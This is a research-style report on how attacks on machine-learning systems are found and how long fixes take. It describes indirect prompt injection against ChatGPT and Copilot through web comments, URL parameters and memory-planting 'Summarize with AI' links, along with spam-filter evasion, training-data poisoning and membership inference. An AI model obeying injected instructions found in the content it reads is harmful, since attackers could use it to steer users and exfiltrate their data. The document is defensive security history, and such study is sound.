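# Where findings in adversarial machine learning come from, and how long they take to reach practice

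## The four attacks, who finds them and how a delay is measured

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defenses against those attacks. A learned system, or model, gets its behavior from examples. To build a spam filter, engineers collect millions of emails that people have already sorted, and a training procedure adjusts the filter until it sorts them the same way. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so engineers can't find a bad one by reading through them. An attacker can tamper with the model's inputs or its training data, or study its outputs for information the owner meant to keep private.

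University researchers, the companies that build the models and independent hackers have all found such attacks. Some flaws are fixed within weeks, but companies have been looking for a general defense against some kinds of attack for years. How long a delay looks depends heavily on which two dates it is measured between.

### The attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a few stickers in the right places on a stop sign could make a car's software read it as a speed limit, while a driver would see ordinary vandalism. An algorithm usually works out the alteration. The wider term "evasion" covers any attack on a trained model through its inputs, including handmade ones such as a spammer's deliberate misspellings.

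Data poisoning means changing a model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. If an email service retrains its spam filter on users' "not spam" clicks, a spammer with a thousand accounts can mark his own messages "not spam" until the filter lets them through. A backdoor is a poisoned behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, the filter might sort every message correctly except those containing one odd phrase. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because the test messages don't contain that phrase.

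Membership inference is using the outputs of a model or a database to work out whether a given record was in the data behind it. Suppose an addiction clinic releases a model trained on its patients' records. Models tend to be more confident on records they were trained on, so someone who knows a colleague's medical details can enter them and check how confident the model's answer is. If the confidence is high enough, they can infer that the colleague was a patient, even though the model never outputs a name.

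Prompt injection affects language models, the kind behind chatbots, which receive their instructions and the material they are working on as one stream of text. A prompt injection is text that a model should treat as data but follows as an instruction. *HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, describes an everyday case. Tenable's researchers set up blogs, left a message in the comment section and asked ChatGPT to summarize the page. The component that reads web pages for ChatGPT followed the comment as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection because the text arrived in a web page, though it could also arrive in an email or a file. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user writes the prompt to get a model to break its own rules.

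Attack names can be misleading. Microsoft (2026) gave the name "AI Recommendation Poisoning" to a trick in which companies hide instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled prompt telling it to remember the company as a trusted source. Despite the word "poisoning", no training data changes. The instruction goes into the assistant's memory, which keeps notes about the user between conversations, so this is prompt injection and belongs in the history of that attack.

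### Who counts as the finder

An academic lab is a research group whose members hold university posts. A company red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf to find flaws. An independent hacker works alone or in a small security firm, and is not employed by a university or the company that makes the product. Independent hackers sometimes earn money from bug bounties, which are programs that pay outsiders for valid reports.

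Many findings don't fit neatly into any of these categories. The most workable way to classify them is by the finder's job at the time of the finding and their relation to the system under attack. If a doctoral student discovers an attack and publishes it after joining a company, the finding is academic, but anything they find after joining is attributed to the company. When only the publication date is known, we have to use the affiliation printed on the paper.

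A paper with university and company authors counts as academic if it studies a kind of model in general, and as red-team work if the company set out to break its own product. Some papers do both. Anyone comparing the sources should run the comparison twice, once with all of these papers counted as academic and once with all of them counted as red-team work. If the ranking flips, it depends on the classification rule and is little evidence of who finds attacks.

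Tenable is hard to classify for a different reason. Like Varonis, a data-security company that has found similar flaws in Microsoft's products, it is not a small firm. But neither company makes the assistants it attacked, and both had to report their findings to a vendor and wait. This report therefore groups them with the independent hackers, though a claim about lone individuals should exclude them.

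Red teams also leave the fewest public records. OpenAI wrote that its automated red teaming was discovering new attack strategies internally before they appeared in the wild. A company that finds and fixes a flaw this way does not have to publish either date, so counts from public documents will tend to understate what red teams find.

### The dates and the formulas

Security researchers have timed ordinary software flaws for decades, and some of their terms also apply to attacks on learned systems. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reviews a 2015 framework called the Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics (VTEM), which names nine dates in the life of a flaw. The first two are when a programmer introduced the flaw and when someone discovered it. Three more are when the vendor was informed of the flaw, acknowledged the report and produced a solution. The other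 four are when the flaw was disclosed to the public, when a third party produced a solution, when someone published an exploit (code that makes use of the flaw), and when an organization implemented the solution on its own machines. The history of an attack on learned systems needs six dates, only some of which have a counterpart in VTEM.

| Date in a finding's history | What has to have happened | Nearest VTEM date |
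|---|---|---|
| First private discovery | Someone knows of the attack and has not published it | Discovered |
| First publication | Anyone can read the paper, post or advisory, or see the talk | Disclosure |
| First demonstration on a deployed product | The attack works on a system that people use | None (exploit published is closest) |
| Instance fix | The vendor closes one reported flaw in one product | Vendor solution |
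| Class mitigation | A defense running in a product makes the whole kind of attack harder | None |
| First known malicious use | Someone turns the attack on people who did not agree to it | None |

The right-hand column has gaps because an attack on machine learning often starts on a laboratory model, and years can pass before anyone tries it on something the public uses. A flaw in ordinary software, by contrast, is in a particular product from the day someone finds it. VTEM also tracks only one flaw at a time, so it has no place for a defense against a whole family of them.

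From its dates VTEM derives these intervals:

- vendor response time = vendor acknowledged − vendor informed
- time to patch = vendor solution − vendor informed
- total time to patch = vendor solution − discovered
- exposure = solution implemented − vendor solution

Exposure, in this sense, is the time an organization takes to install an available fix. This measure is less useful for a chatbot that runs on the vendor's servers. Microsoft told users in its record of a 2026 flaw in the Copilot assistant that it had already dealt with the problem and that they didn't need to do anything. For such a service, nearly all the exposure that matters occurs before the vendor's fix.

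For a whole kind of attack, the natural measure is a longer one:

- class lag = first class mitigation − first publication

A class mitigation has to make every form of the attack harder in a product that people use, but it does not have to end the attack.

The formulas are simple, but the data for them are poor. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 publicly catalogued flaws with evidence of exploitation and looked for the dates that VTEM requires. None of the records gave the date when the vendor learned of the flaw or the date when it acknowledged it, so the researchers could not compute vendor response time or time to patch.

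Their work also shows how mixing up two kinds of date can distort a count. In a first measurement, 2,225 of 5,620 supposed exploitation dates were actually the days when someone published exploit code. After they moved those entries to a separate category, the number of flaws "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86. The same mistake is easy to make with attacks on AI, where striking demonstrations get reported as attacks.

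A date of first known use is also only an upper limit on when the use began, since someone has to notice it and record it. Microsoft's report on the "Summarize with AI" buttons, published on February 10, 2026, described 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, which its researchers had found over 60 days in links that passed through email. So the practice began no later than that winter, and quite possibly well before. Every case involved a real business rather than a criminal group, so calling the use "malicious" is a stretch, but the people who clicked had not agreed to have their assistants changed. Microsoft counted attempts, and how many of them worked varied by assistant and over time.

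### A worked example

Tenable publishes dated logs of its dealings with vendors, which makes its advisories unusually useful for measuring delays. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) describes a convenience feature that let a ChatGPT web address include a question. When the page opened, ChatGPT's website put the question in the chat box and submitted it without waiting for the user to confirm. Whoever wrote the link could therefore use the prompt to change how the chatbot behaved, save an instruction to its memory, or send it to a web page that held further instructions.

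Tenable reported this to OpenAI on April 15, 2025, and wrote again on April 21. On April 22 OpenAI had a fix running for 1% of users, and on April 30 it told Tenable that the fix had reached all users. On May 6 Tenable found that the problem remained, and on May 8 OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas for fixing it. Tenable asked for news on May 18 and June 4, and on June 7 OpenAI was still working on it. On July 10 Tenable reminded OpenAI that it planned to publish on July 14. OpenAI answered on July 11 that it had improved its check on links and had restricted the automatic submission, using a label that browsers attach to a request to show whether it came from another site.

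| Interval | Dates used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor response time | April 15 to April 22 | At most 7 days (no acknowledgment has a date) |
| Time to patch, April fix | April 15 to April 30 | 15 days, but the flaw was still open on day 21 |
| Time to patch, July fix | April 15 to July 11 | Between 53 and 87 days |
| Total time to patch | Discovery has no date | At least as long as the time to patch |
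| Exposure | April 22 to April 30 | 8 days for the April fix to reach everyone; unknown for the July fix |
| Report to planned publication | April 15 to July 14 | 90 days |

The third row gives a range because the log doesn't show exactly when a working fix went live. OpenAI had none on day 53 and announced one on day 87, but may have deployed it some time before the announcement. The choice of which fix to count matters more than this uncertainty. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy use the earliest recorded fix as the patch date, which is sensible for thousands of records that no one can read individually. In this log, their rule would give a delay of at most 15 days by counting a fix that did not work.

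Even the July fix was an instance fix, changing how one company's website handled one kind of link. In January 2026 Varonis disclosed a one-click attack on Microsoft's Copilot that used the same sort of address. Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) credits Tenable's work on ChatGPT and another firm's work on the search assistant Perplexity, and describes the flaw as one of "a broader class". According to The Next Web, Varonis had reported the flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, about a month after OpenAI's July fix. Microsoft patched it in January. Varonis reported another Copilot flaw of this type in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026, according to *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)*, a notice from Sri Lanka CERT, the country's computer emergency team.

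The web-address flaw was one of seven vulnerabilities and techniques in *HackedGPT*, and Tenable's researchers confirmed that several of these still worked on ChatGPT 5. They expected no systematic fix for prompt injection in the near future. That December, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The latest example is from November 2026, when The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) described an already patched flaw that let crafted content extract chat data despite Lockdown Mode's restrictions.

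### Findings that are still waiting

Some findings have no end date yet. Tenable had one before the web-address flaw. ChatGPT checks links and images before it displays them, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) describes a way around that check. Tenable sent OpenAI the full report on December 10, 2024, and OpenAI acknowledged it the same day, so the vendor response time was zero days. Tenable then asked for updates six times, but there was still no fix as of the last log entry, on March 4, 2025.

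The time to patch in this case is "at least 84 days". Bonhomme and Dulaunoy also measure such cases up to the day of the calculation and mark them as ongoing. The figure can also grow with new evidence. Tenable's later demonstrations against ChatGPT 5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still relied on the bypass, so the wait was at least about eight months.

Leaving out open cases because they have no final number makes delays look shorter than they are. In an invented example, three findings got a class mitigation after one, two and three years, and a fourth is still waiting after twelve. Including the fourth raises the average delay from 2 years to at least 4.5. The median rises only from 2 to 2.5 years, and it stays at 2.5 however long the fourth case remains open. This is a good reason to prefer medians when fewer than half the cases are open.

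The same effect appears on a larger scale in real data. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI systems can do to find and fix software flaws, gives figures for syzbot, an automated system that reports bugs in the Linux kernel. Of 8,387 reports between 2019 and 2023, maintainers fixed 2,168 (26%) within 90 days. The median time to fix for those 2,168 cannot exceed 90 days, but the median for all the reports must be longer, because about three quarters were still open on day 90.

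This affects recent findings most. An attack first published four years ago cannot have a measured lag of ten years, and any mitigation it already has must have come within those four years. Comparing its lag with that of a much older attack is fair only if the count includes the open cases for both.

### How long ordinary software takes

Eighty-seven days is shorter than the median time from report to fix that Lbath and colleagues found in a sample of 1,417 security advisories. That median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. All of these advisories come from one organization, the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of flaws from outside researchers and passes them to the vendors with a 120-day deadline. The medians stayed below 120 days in all eleven years, which suggests that the deadline strongly influences when vendors release fixes. OpenAI's July fix, which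 came three days before Tenable's publication date, fits that pattern.

The sample includes only fixed cases, so it has the bias just described, and the true typical wait is longer by an unknown amount. The latest quarter's figure of 148 days stands out, but it is based on six weeks of data and 28 cases. Other channels are faster. In 2025, Google fixed the Chrome flaws that outsiders reported in a median of 44 days.

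Compared with these figures, OpenAI's 87 days look ordinary and Microsoft's two Copilot fixes look slow. The records date some of these events only to the month, so the January 2026 patch came between 123 and 183 days after the report, and the August patch between 230 and 260. Three cases are far too few to judge AI vendors in general, and all three are instance fixes.

Memory safety is probably the best comparison in ordinary software for class mitigations. Attackers have exploited memory errors, in which a program reads or writes where it shouldn't, since at least the Morris worm of 1988. Programming languages that rule out most of these errors are the best-supported defense that Lbath and colleagues found. On Google's Android, memory errors fell from 76% of platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. That shift took six years on a single platform and began three decades after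 the worm.

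## 2002 to 2012: spam filters are attacked before the theory exists

Spam filters were probably the first machine-learning systems that many people had a financial reason to fool, and spammers were already trying when researchers began to write about it. Computer scientists first applied naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, to spam in 1998, and the programmer Paul Graham did much to popularize the approach. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), Graham argued that spammers could get around any other barrier but had to deliver their message, so software that recognized the message would stop them.

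That essay came out in August 2002. By the following January, Graham-Cumming (2003) had listed eleven tricks in *The Spammer's Compendium*, all found while reading spam to improve POPFile, his free filter. Spammers swapped letters for digits, put spaces inside words, or split them with HTML comments that the reader never saw. They added random words in white text on a white background, or hid a whole news story where a mail program wouldn't display it. Some sent messages that contained only pictures.

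In August 2003, Graham's *So Far, So Good* reported spam designed to get past Bayesian filters, though his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. Five months later, Delio's *Random Acts of Spamness* (2004) quoted Anthony Baxter, a developer of the free filter SpamBayes, as saying that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of random text. Until recently, he had seen one or two such messages a week.

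### How added words change the score

A naive Bayes filter learns by counting how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If 10% of spam messages contain a word but only 1% of legitimate ones do, finding it in a message multiplies the odds of spam by ten. The filter starts from the general odds that a message is spam and multiplies in one ratio for each word:

odds of spam = P(spam)/P(legitimate) × P(word 1 | spam)/P(word 1 | legitimate) × P(word 2 | spam)/P(word 2 | legitimate) × …

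Here P(word | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word. The filter blocks a message if the odds that it is spam exceed a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. If a spammer pastes in a block of ten words typical of legitimate mail, the filter counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence that the message is legitimate.

Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* reports figures from a working filter. The word "free" had a spam probability of 97.8% in a subject line, 90.9% in a web address and 65.5% in the body of a message. As odds, these are about 45, 10 and 1.9 to 1. The rest of this example is invented. Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the starting odds are 1 to 1, and an advertisement contains "free" in all three places. Its odds of being spam are the product of the three, about 850 to 1. The filter blocks anything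 with a spam probability above 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The spammer then adds words that are four times as common in the recipient's legitimate mail as in spam, and each one divides the odds by four.

| Message | Odds of spam | Spam probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement alone | 850 to 1 | 99.9% | Blocked |
| With two good words | 53 to 1 | 98% | Blocked |
| With three good words | 13 to 1 | 93% | Blocked |
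| With four good words | 3.3 to 1 | 77% | Delivered |

The sales pitch hasn't changed, and the recipient can still read it. Programmers usually take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. Each word then has a weight, positive for spammy words and negative for good ones. The filter adds up the weights and compares the total with a threshold.

Spammers have trouble finding out which words are good. Graham had argued in December 2002 that the best ones, such as the names of friends or terms from someone's work, differ for each recipient and that spammers had no way to learn them. Baxter made the same point using the example of a friend who wrote emails about 1960s Corvettes. Words that looked innocent in that friend's mail wouldn't have helped a spammer much with Baxter's filter.

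### The first measurements

Graham-Cumming tested whether added words could get spam past POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter, and presented the results at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reports that adding random words to a short spam message almost never worked, with only 0.04% of the altered messages delivered. His second attack used feedback. He sent one user 10,000 messages with different random words, each containing a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender see when someone has opened the message. He then trained a second Bayesian filter on the words that had got through and used it to find a small set that could get a spam message past POPFile.

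The attack took ten thousand messages to reach one inbox, and blocking remote images stops it completely. But so many messages may not have been necessary. In *spam classification breaker*, a reply on the SpamBayes mailing list that February, a contributor suggested taking words from Graham-Cumming's own web pages and public posts instead.

Graham-Cumming is hard to classify as a finder. The listing for another of his talks that year, *What Spammers Are Doing to Get Around Bayesian Filtering* (Graham-Cumming, 2004), gives his affiliation as the software company Electric Cloud, so he wasn't an academic. He had written the product himself, so he wasn't an outsider to it either. He was closest to a one-person red team with no company behind it.

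Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu of the University of California, Davis, noted in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* that little research on such attacks existed and that filter developers mostly reacted to whatever spammers did. They tried a simple improvement, drawing the added words from a list of common English words instead of a whole dictionary. With 100 common words added, SpamBayes classified 943 of 1,000 variants of a spam message as legitimate. With 100 dictionary words, it classified none as legitimate, though it was unsure about 978. Another filter, CRM114, caught every variant of both kinds. The SpamBayes result may overstate the filter's vulnerability, because the test messages had very little header information, and Graham-Cumming reported criticism that real filters rely heavily on headers.

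### Evasion as a game, and what it costs

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues at the University of Washington sought a general method rather than tests of particular tricks. They started from what spammers were already doing, adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones, and modeled the contest between spammer and filter as a game with gains and losses for each side. In one version, the spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses one point for each added word, so the spammer can add up to 20 words to get a message through without a net loss.

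On a collection with 481 spam messages, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 before the attack and all of them after it. The researchers then built a filter that anticipates the attack, and it missed only 93. For each incoming message, this filter estimates which more obvious spam messages a rational spammer could have disguised to look like it, and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

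That recovery generously assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer plays exactly as the filter expects. Even so, the contest didn't settle when the researchers repeated it. Words that spammers used in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them, and then the words no longer suggested spam.

Lowd (University of Washington) and Meek (Microsoft Research) called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning* (2005). Their attacker can only send test messages and see which ones the filter blocks. They proved that if the filter adds up word weights and every changed word counts equally, this attacker can always find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages grows only polynomially with the number of words the filter knows, so the search stays feasible for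 large vocabularies.

The attack was feasible but required many test messages. Against a naive Bayes filter, the typical successful search ended with 23 changed words after about 261,000 test messages. Limiting the search to 1,000 common words cut the number of tests to about 25,000 but raised the number of changed words to 34. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes, the attack could not start because the attacker couldn't find two messages that differed by one word and fell on opposite sides of the filter's threshold.

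A spammer would rather have one list of words that works on many messages. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how long such a list has to be, using filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labeled. The figures are for getting half of the currently blocked spam past a filter:

| How the attacker finds the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
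|---|---|---|
| Public texts only, no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search with test messages | 59 words (about 3,100 tests) | 20 words (about 4,300 tests) |
| Thorough search with test messages | 29 words (about 62,000 tests) | 9 words (about 69,000 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter also adds up word weights but sets them differently. When nobody attacked it, it was the more accurate of the two filters, missing 31% less spam. But an attacker who could run tests needed to add far fewer words to get spam past it, because it gave some words very large weights that a patient attacker could find.

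The 112 words were chosen because they were common in old Reuters news articles but rare in a public archive of spam. An attacker can find such words without knowing anything about a particular recipient, which undercuts Graham's 2002 argument, at least for filters shared by many users. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because spammers had used so many of them. The filters in these tests blocked 10% of legitimate mail, more than most users would accept. In a brief trial at 5%, the filters were even more vulnerable.

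*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) cite this work against the common belief that the field began in 2014. The field's starting date is relevant to the later dispute over who first found adversarial examples.

### A classification of attacks, and the first poisoning results

In March 2006 Marco Barreno, Blaine Nelson and three colleagues published "Can Machine Learning Be Secure?", which introduced a way to classify attacks on any learned system using three questions. Their group at the University of California, Berkeley, restated the classification in terms of spam two years later.

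| Question | Possible answers | Example with a spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| What can the attacker influence? | The training data (causative) or only the inputs to a finished model (exploratory) | Poisoning the filter, or adding good words |
| Which error does the attacker want? | Missed attacks (integrity) or false alarms (availability) | Delivering spam, or burying legitimate mail |
| How narrow is the aim? | One kind of input (targeted) or inputs in general (indiscriminate) | Hiding a rival's bid, or making the filter useless |

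Almost all earlier attacks had been exploratory and aimed at getting spam delivered. The classification made attackers' other options easier to see, and the Berkeley group tried some of them next.

Some theory of poisoning already existed. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li published limits on how much error an adversary can cause by controlling a given fraction of the training data. There were also earlier experiments on spam filters. Graham-Cumming described a 2004 report from Dalhousie University in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. In one test, the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam fell from 84% to 67%. Graham-Cumming's own poisoning attack two years later took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defeat.

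In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described a more worrying attack in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They made SpamBayes distrust legitimate mail instead of trying to get spam delivered. The attacker sends messages full of ordinary words, the user or the filter correctly labels them as spam, and those words become evidence of spam when the filter is next trained.

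SpamBayes gives each word a raw score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam), based on the shares of spam and legitimate messages that contain it:

score = share of spam ÷ (share of spam + share of legitimate mail)

In an invented example with 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a spam score of 0.05. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages and its score rises to 0.51. The word was a strong sign of legitimate mail, but it no longer helps the filter tell the two apart. A hundred extra appearances have this much effect because most words appear in only a small share of messages. One long message can shift the scores of tens of thousands of words at once.

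In the experiment, attack messages equal to 1% of a 10,000-message training set made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The most effective practical version used 90,000 common words from Usenet, a set of internet discussion forums, including slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, so a filter that checked message length might have detected it.

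A narrower attack targeted a single expected email, such as a competitor's bid. The researchers changed how SpamBayes classified 60% of their 20 target emails, using 300 attack messages and correctly guessing only 30% of the words in each target.

They also tested a defense, Reject On Negative Impact, which trains a small filter with and without each new message and discards the message if including it causes too many errors. It caught every broad attack message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the narrow attack because the harm appears only when the target email arrives.

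The Berkeley attacks relied on a person's judgment about which words to include. In "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012), Battista Biggio of the University of Cagliari, with Nelson and Pavel Laskov, then at the University of Tübingen, used a calculation to choose the false training data instead. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. The training examples nearest the boundary determine its position, so one well-placed false example can move it.

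To find that place, the attacker starts with a mislabeled example, trains the model with it, and measures the model's error on separate data. The attacker then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change to the example would increase that error fastest, moves the example a little in that direction, retrains the model, and repeats until the error stops rising. The gradient is hard to compute because the example affects the error only through the retrained model. For a support vector machine, the attacker can calculate how the boundary responds to a small change instead of trying every direction. The method requires no knowledge of spam or language, and later researchers could apply the same approach to other models.

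### What filter operators did

Filter developers mostly responded to spam they had already seen. When Graham-Cumming gave his 2003 talk, POPFile already removed HTML comments, rejoined spaced-out letters and ignored text hidden in fake tags. He did not yet have a good way to handle spam written in JavaScript. The SpamBayes developers were slower to add special rules. Malayter (2003), in *spam designed to defeat Bayesian filters*, told their mailing list that the developers had rejected most proposals for ignoring nearly invisible text because these hadn't increased the amount of spam caught. The filter could usually identify such messages from their links and headers anyway.

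Changing how the filter was trained seems to have helped more. In January 2004 a user named anthony_baxter, presumably the SpamBayes developer, wrote on Slashdot (2004) that training on everything had made his filter vulnerable to random words. He discarded his training data and retrained only on messages that the filter hadn't scored with complete certainty. That November Graham-Cumming (2004), by then at the security company Sophos, said in *Novelty, Trends and Questions* that spammers' tricks changed monthly and filters needed updates at least daily.

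Some operators looked at the sender rather than the words. Steve Linford of Spamhaus, which publishes blocklists of spam sources, told Delio that Spamhaus treated random text as proof of deliberate evasion and acted more harshly against spammers who used it. Spamhaus was therefore responding through sender reputation by January 2004, but his account doesn't establish when the big email providers began to weigh reputation, or whether these tricks contributed to that decision.

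Biggio and Roli write that spammers invented image spam in 2005, by putting the message inside an attached image, and that large volumes followed in 2006 and 2007. Graham-Cumming's 2003 slides already show the basic idea, though his example linked to images on a website instead of attaching them. Defenders responded to the 2006–2007 wave by keeping fingerprints of known spam images and using text recognition to read the words in new ones. Spammers then added visual noise to defeat both methods, and defenders trained classifiers on how the images looked. The first broad defenses therefore came one to two years after 2005, or three to four years after the 2003 slides.

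It is much harder to show that any of this came from the papers. Researchers clearly drew on practice. Wittel and Wu cited Graham-Cumming's catalogue of tricks, and Lowd and Meek used Hotmail's data and thanked Geoff Hulten of Microsoft. According to conference notes on an Apache wiki, Hulten tracked spammers' methods through the same volunteers. There is also evidence that practitioners read the research, but not that they adopted it. SpamBayes developers discussed Wittel and Wu's results on their mailing list and offered counterevidence. Graham-Cumming reviewed the 2004 and 2005 papers for the security industry and recommended retraining filters regularly and giving spammers no feedback. These sources contain no example of a filter that changed because of a paper. However, they come mainly from researchers and developers of free filters, and a large provider could easily have acted on the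 research without announcing it.

Retraining shows why credit is hard to assign. Lowd and Meek found that their attacks cut the amount of spam a naive Bayes filter blocked by 63% to 87%, and that retraining on attacked messages restored its performance. It was the only defense they found effective. But POPFile users were already correcting their filters in January 2003, so the defense was in use before anyone had measured the attack. If regular retraining counts as a class mitigation, the class lag for good-word attacks is zero or negative. Retraining didn't end the contest, and Zdziarski (2008) complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that machine learning had "degenerated" into a game of cat and mouse. Retraining also gives attackers a way to poison the filter. Nelson and colleagues reported only a small laboratory test of their defense against poisoning, so there is no deployment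 date from which to calculate its lag.

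## 2008 to 2026: membership inference, from genome databases to private training

Membership inference began with DNA, several years before anyone tried it on a machine-learning model. In 2008, researchers at the Translational Genomics Research Institute in Phoenix and the University of California, Los Angeles, were working on a forensic method to tell whether a particular suspect was among hundreds of people who had touched a gun. The method worked, and it could also find individuals in statistics that medical researchers had been posting online in the belief that this was impossible.

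Those statistics came from genome-wide association studies, which look for genetic causes of a disease by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Such a study reports how frequent a variant is in each group, at each of several hundred thousand places where human DNA commonly varies. Anyone who could show that a person was in the patient group would learn that the person had the disease.

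### Finding one person in an average

Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, compared three numbers at each site. Y is the frequency of the variant in the person's own DNA, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people carry two copies. M is the frequency in the pool, and Pop is the frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. The distance measure for one site is:

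D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|

D is positive when the person is closer to the pool than to the reference population. The test averages D over all s sites and divides by the standard error:

T = mean(D) ÷ (SD(D) ÷ √s)

For someone outside the pool, T should be near zero. For someone in it, T should be positive.

An example with invented but realistic numbers shows why this works. In a pool of 1,000 people, one person shifts the frequencies toward their own by about 0.0003 on average. Chance differences between the pool and the reference population are about 0.01 at each site, roughly thirty times larger, so a single site reveals almost nothing. But chance differences go in both directions, so they mostly cancel out when averaged over many sites. Over 50,000 independent sites, the error in the average falls to 0.01 ÷ √50,000, or about 0.000045. The person's contribution is more than six times that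 error, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries.

In the team's simulations, 10,000 to 50,000 sites were enough to detect someone who made up between 10% and 0.1% of a mixture. The researchers also mixed real DNA samples, and in every mixture of more than 40 people they identified all the contributors with no false positives. In two-person mixtures, close relatives of a contributor tested positive too, so a parent's DNA could reveal that their child had contributed. The attacker needs a detailed genetic profile of the target or a relative from another source, and few people outside research had such a profile in 2008.

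### Why the NIH acted within weeks

The researchers warned the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in July 2008, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*. NIH scientists replicated the work, as Couzin (2008) reported in *Good for Cops, Bad for NIH*. On August 25, four days before the paper came out, the agency removed the pooled statistics from the public parts of its databases, which covered more than 60,000 patients. By August 28 the Wellcome Trust's research consortium in Britain and the Broad Institute in Boston had also withdrawn their data, according to an NIH fact sheet (2008). Both acted after a warning from the NIH, according to GenomeWeb News' *Forensic Breakthrough Stirs NIH to Close GWAS Data from Public View* (2008).

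The time from report to fix was therefore between 25 and 55 days, and the class lag was minus four days. The withdrawal only loosely counts as a class mitigation, because it made the attack harder on several large databases but journals and other websites had published the same kind of statistics. Scientists had also downloaded the NIH's data 491 times, according to American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back*, and nobody could withdraw those copies.

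Three features of the case could explain the speed. One agency controlled the data and already had an application system for individual genetic records, so it could move the files there without building a new system. The step was also reversible and mainly inconvenienced researchers, some of whom complained to Nature News that it was premature, as Open Access News (2008) noted. Finally, the agency had an obligation to the participants, most of whom had signed consent forms after they had been promised that their information would stay private. NIH officials spoke at the time about confidentiality and caution rather than a particular law, so the evidence for a legal duty is weaker than the evidence for a promise.

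Two later cases suggest that these conditions help but aren't enough. In 2012 researchers found a way to link a person's DNA to anonymous records in another kind of public research database. The NIH hosted one of the largest such databases and took no new steps, as Kaiser (2012) reported in *NIH Unperturbed by New Way of Peering into Personal Genomic Data*. The agency had the same power to withdraw data as in 2008 and similar obligations to participants. In 2013 a team at the Whitehead Institute identified nearly 50 participants in a genetic study and told the NIH before publishing. Two NIH institutes then moved some demographic details out of public view, according to Baylor College of Medicine. A plausible reason for the different responses is that hiding a few demographic details takes much less away from researchers than closing a whole database.

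The 2008 restriction lasted until November 2018, when the NIH restored open access to summary results from most of the studies it supports. According to NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, consultations had pointed to large benefits and a low risk to participants. Summary results had kept appearing in papers and other public databases, and the agency knew of no case outside research in which anyone had used them to match a person to a study. That is only weak evidence that nobody did, since an employer or insurer who did so would have no reason to disclose it. The NIH kept restrictions for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatizing traits. In December 2025 it proposed a broader policy on access to research data, and in the Federal Register (2025) it gave genomic summary results as an example of data that typically should not need controls.

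NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) bars researchers from sharing generative models trained on the agency's restricted genetic data, except with collaborators who also have approval. Researchers must also delete the models when the project ends. The concern is that a model could disclose its training data, a risk researchers first demonstrated for commercial machine-learning services in 2016.

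### Shadow models

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues attacked models that customers could build by uploading data to Google or Amazon. The researchers, from Cornell Tech and the French institute INRIA, posted the paper in October 2016 and presented it in 2017. Their attacker can't look inside the model and sees only its output probabilities, such as "70% bargain hunter, 20% gourmet". The attacker can expect the model to be more confident on its training records, but doesn't know what that extra confidence looks like for this particular model.

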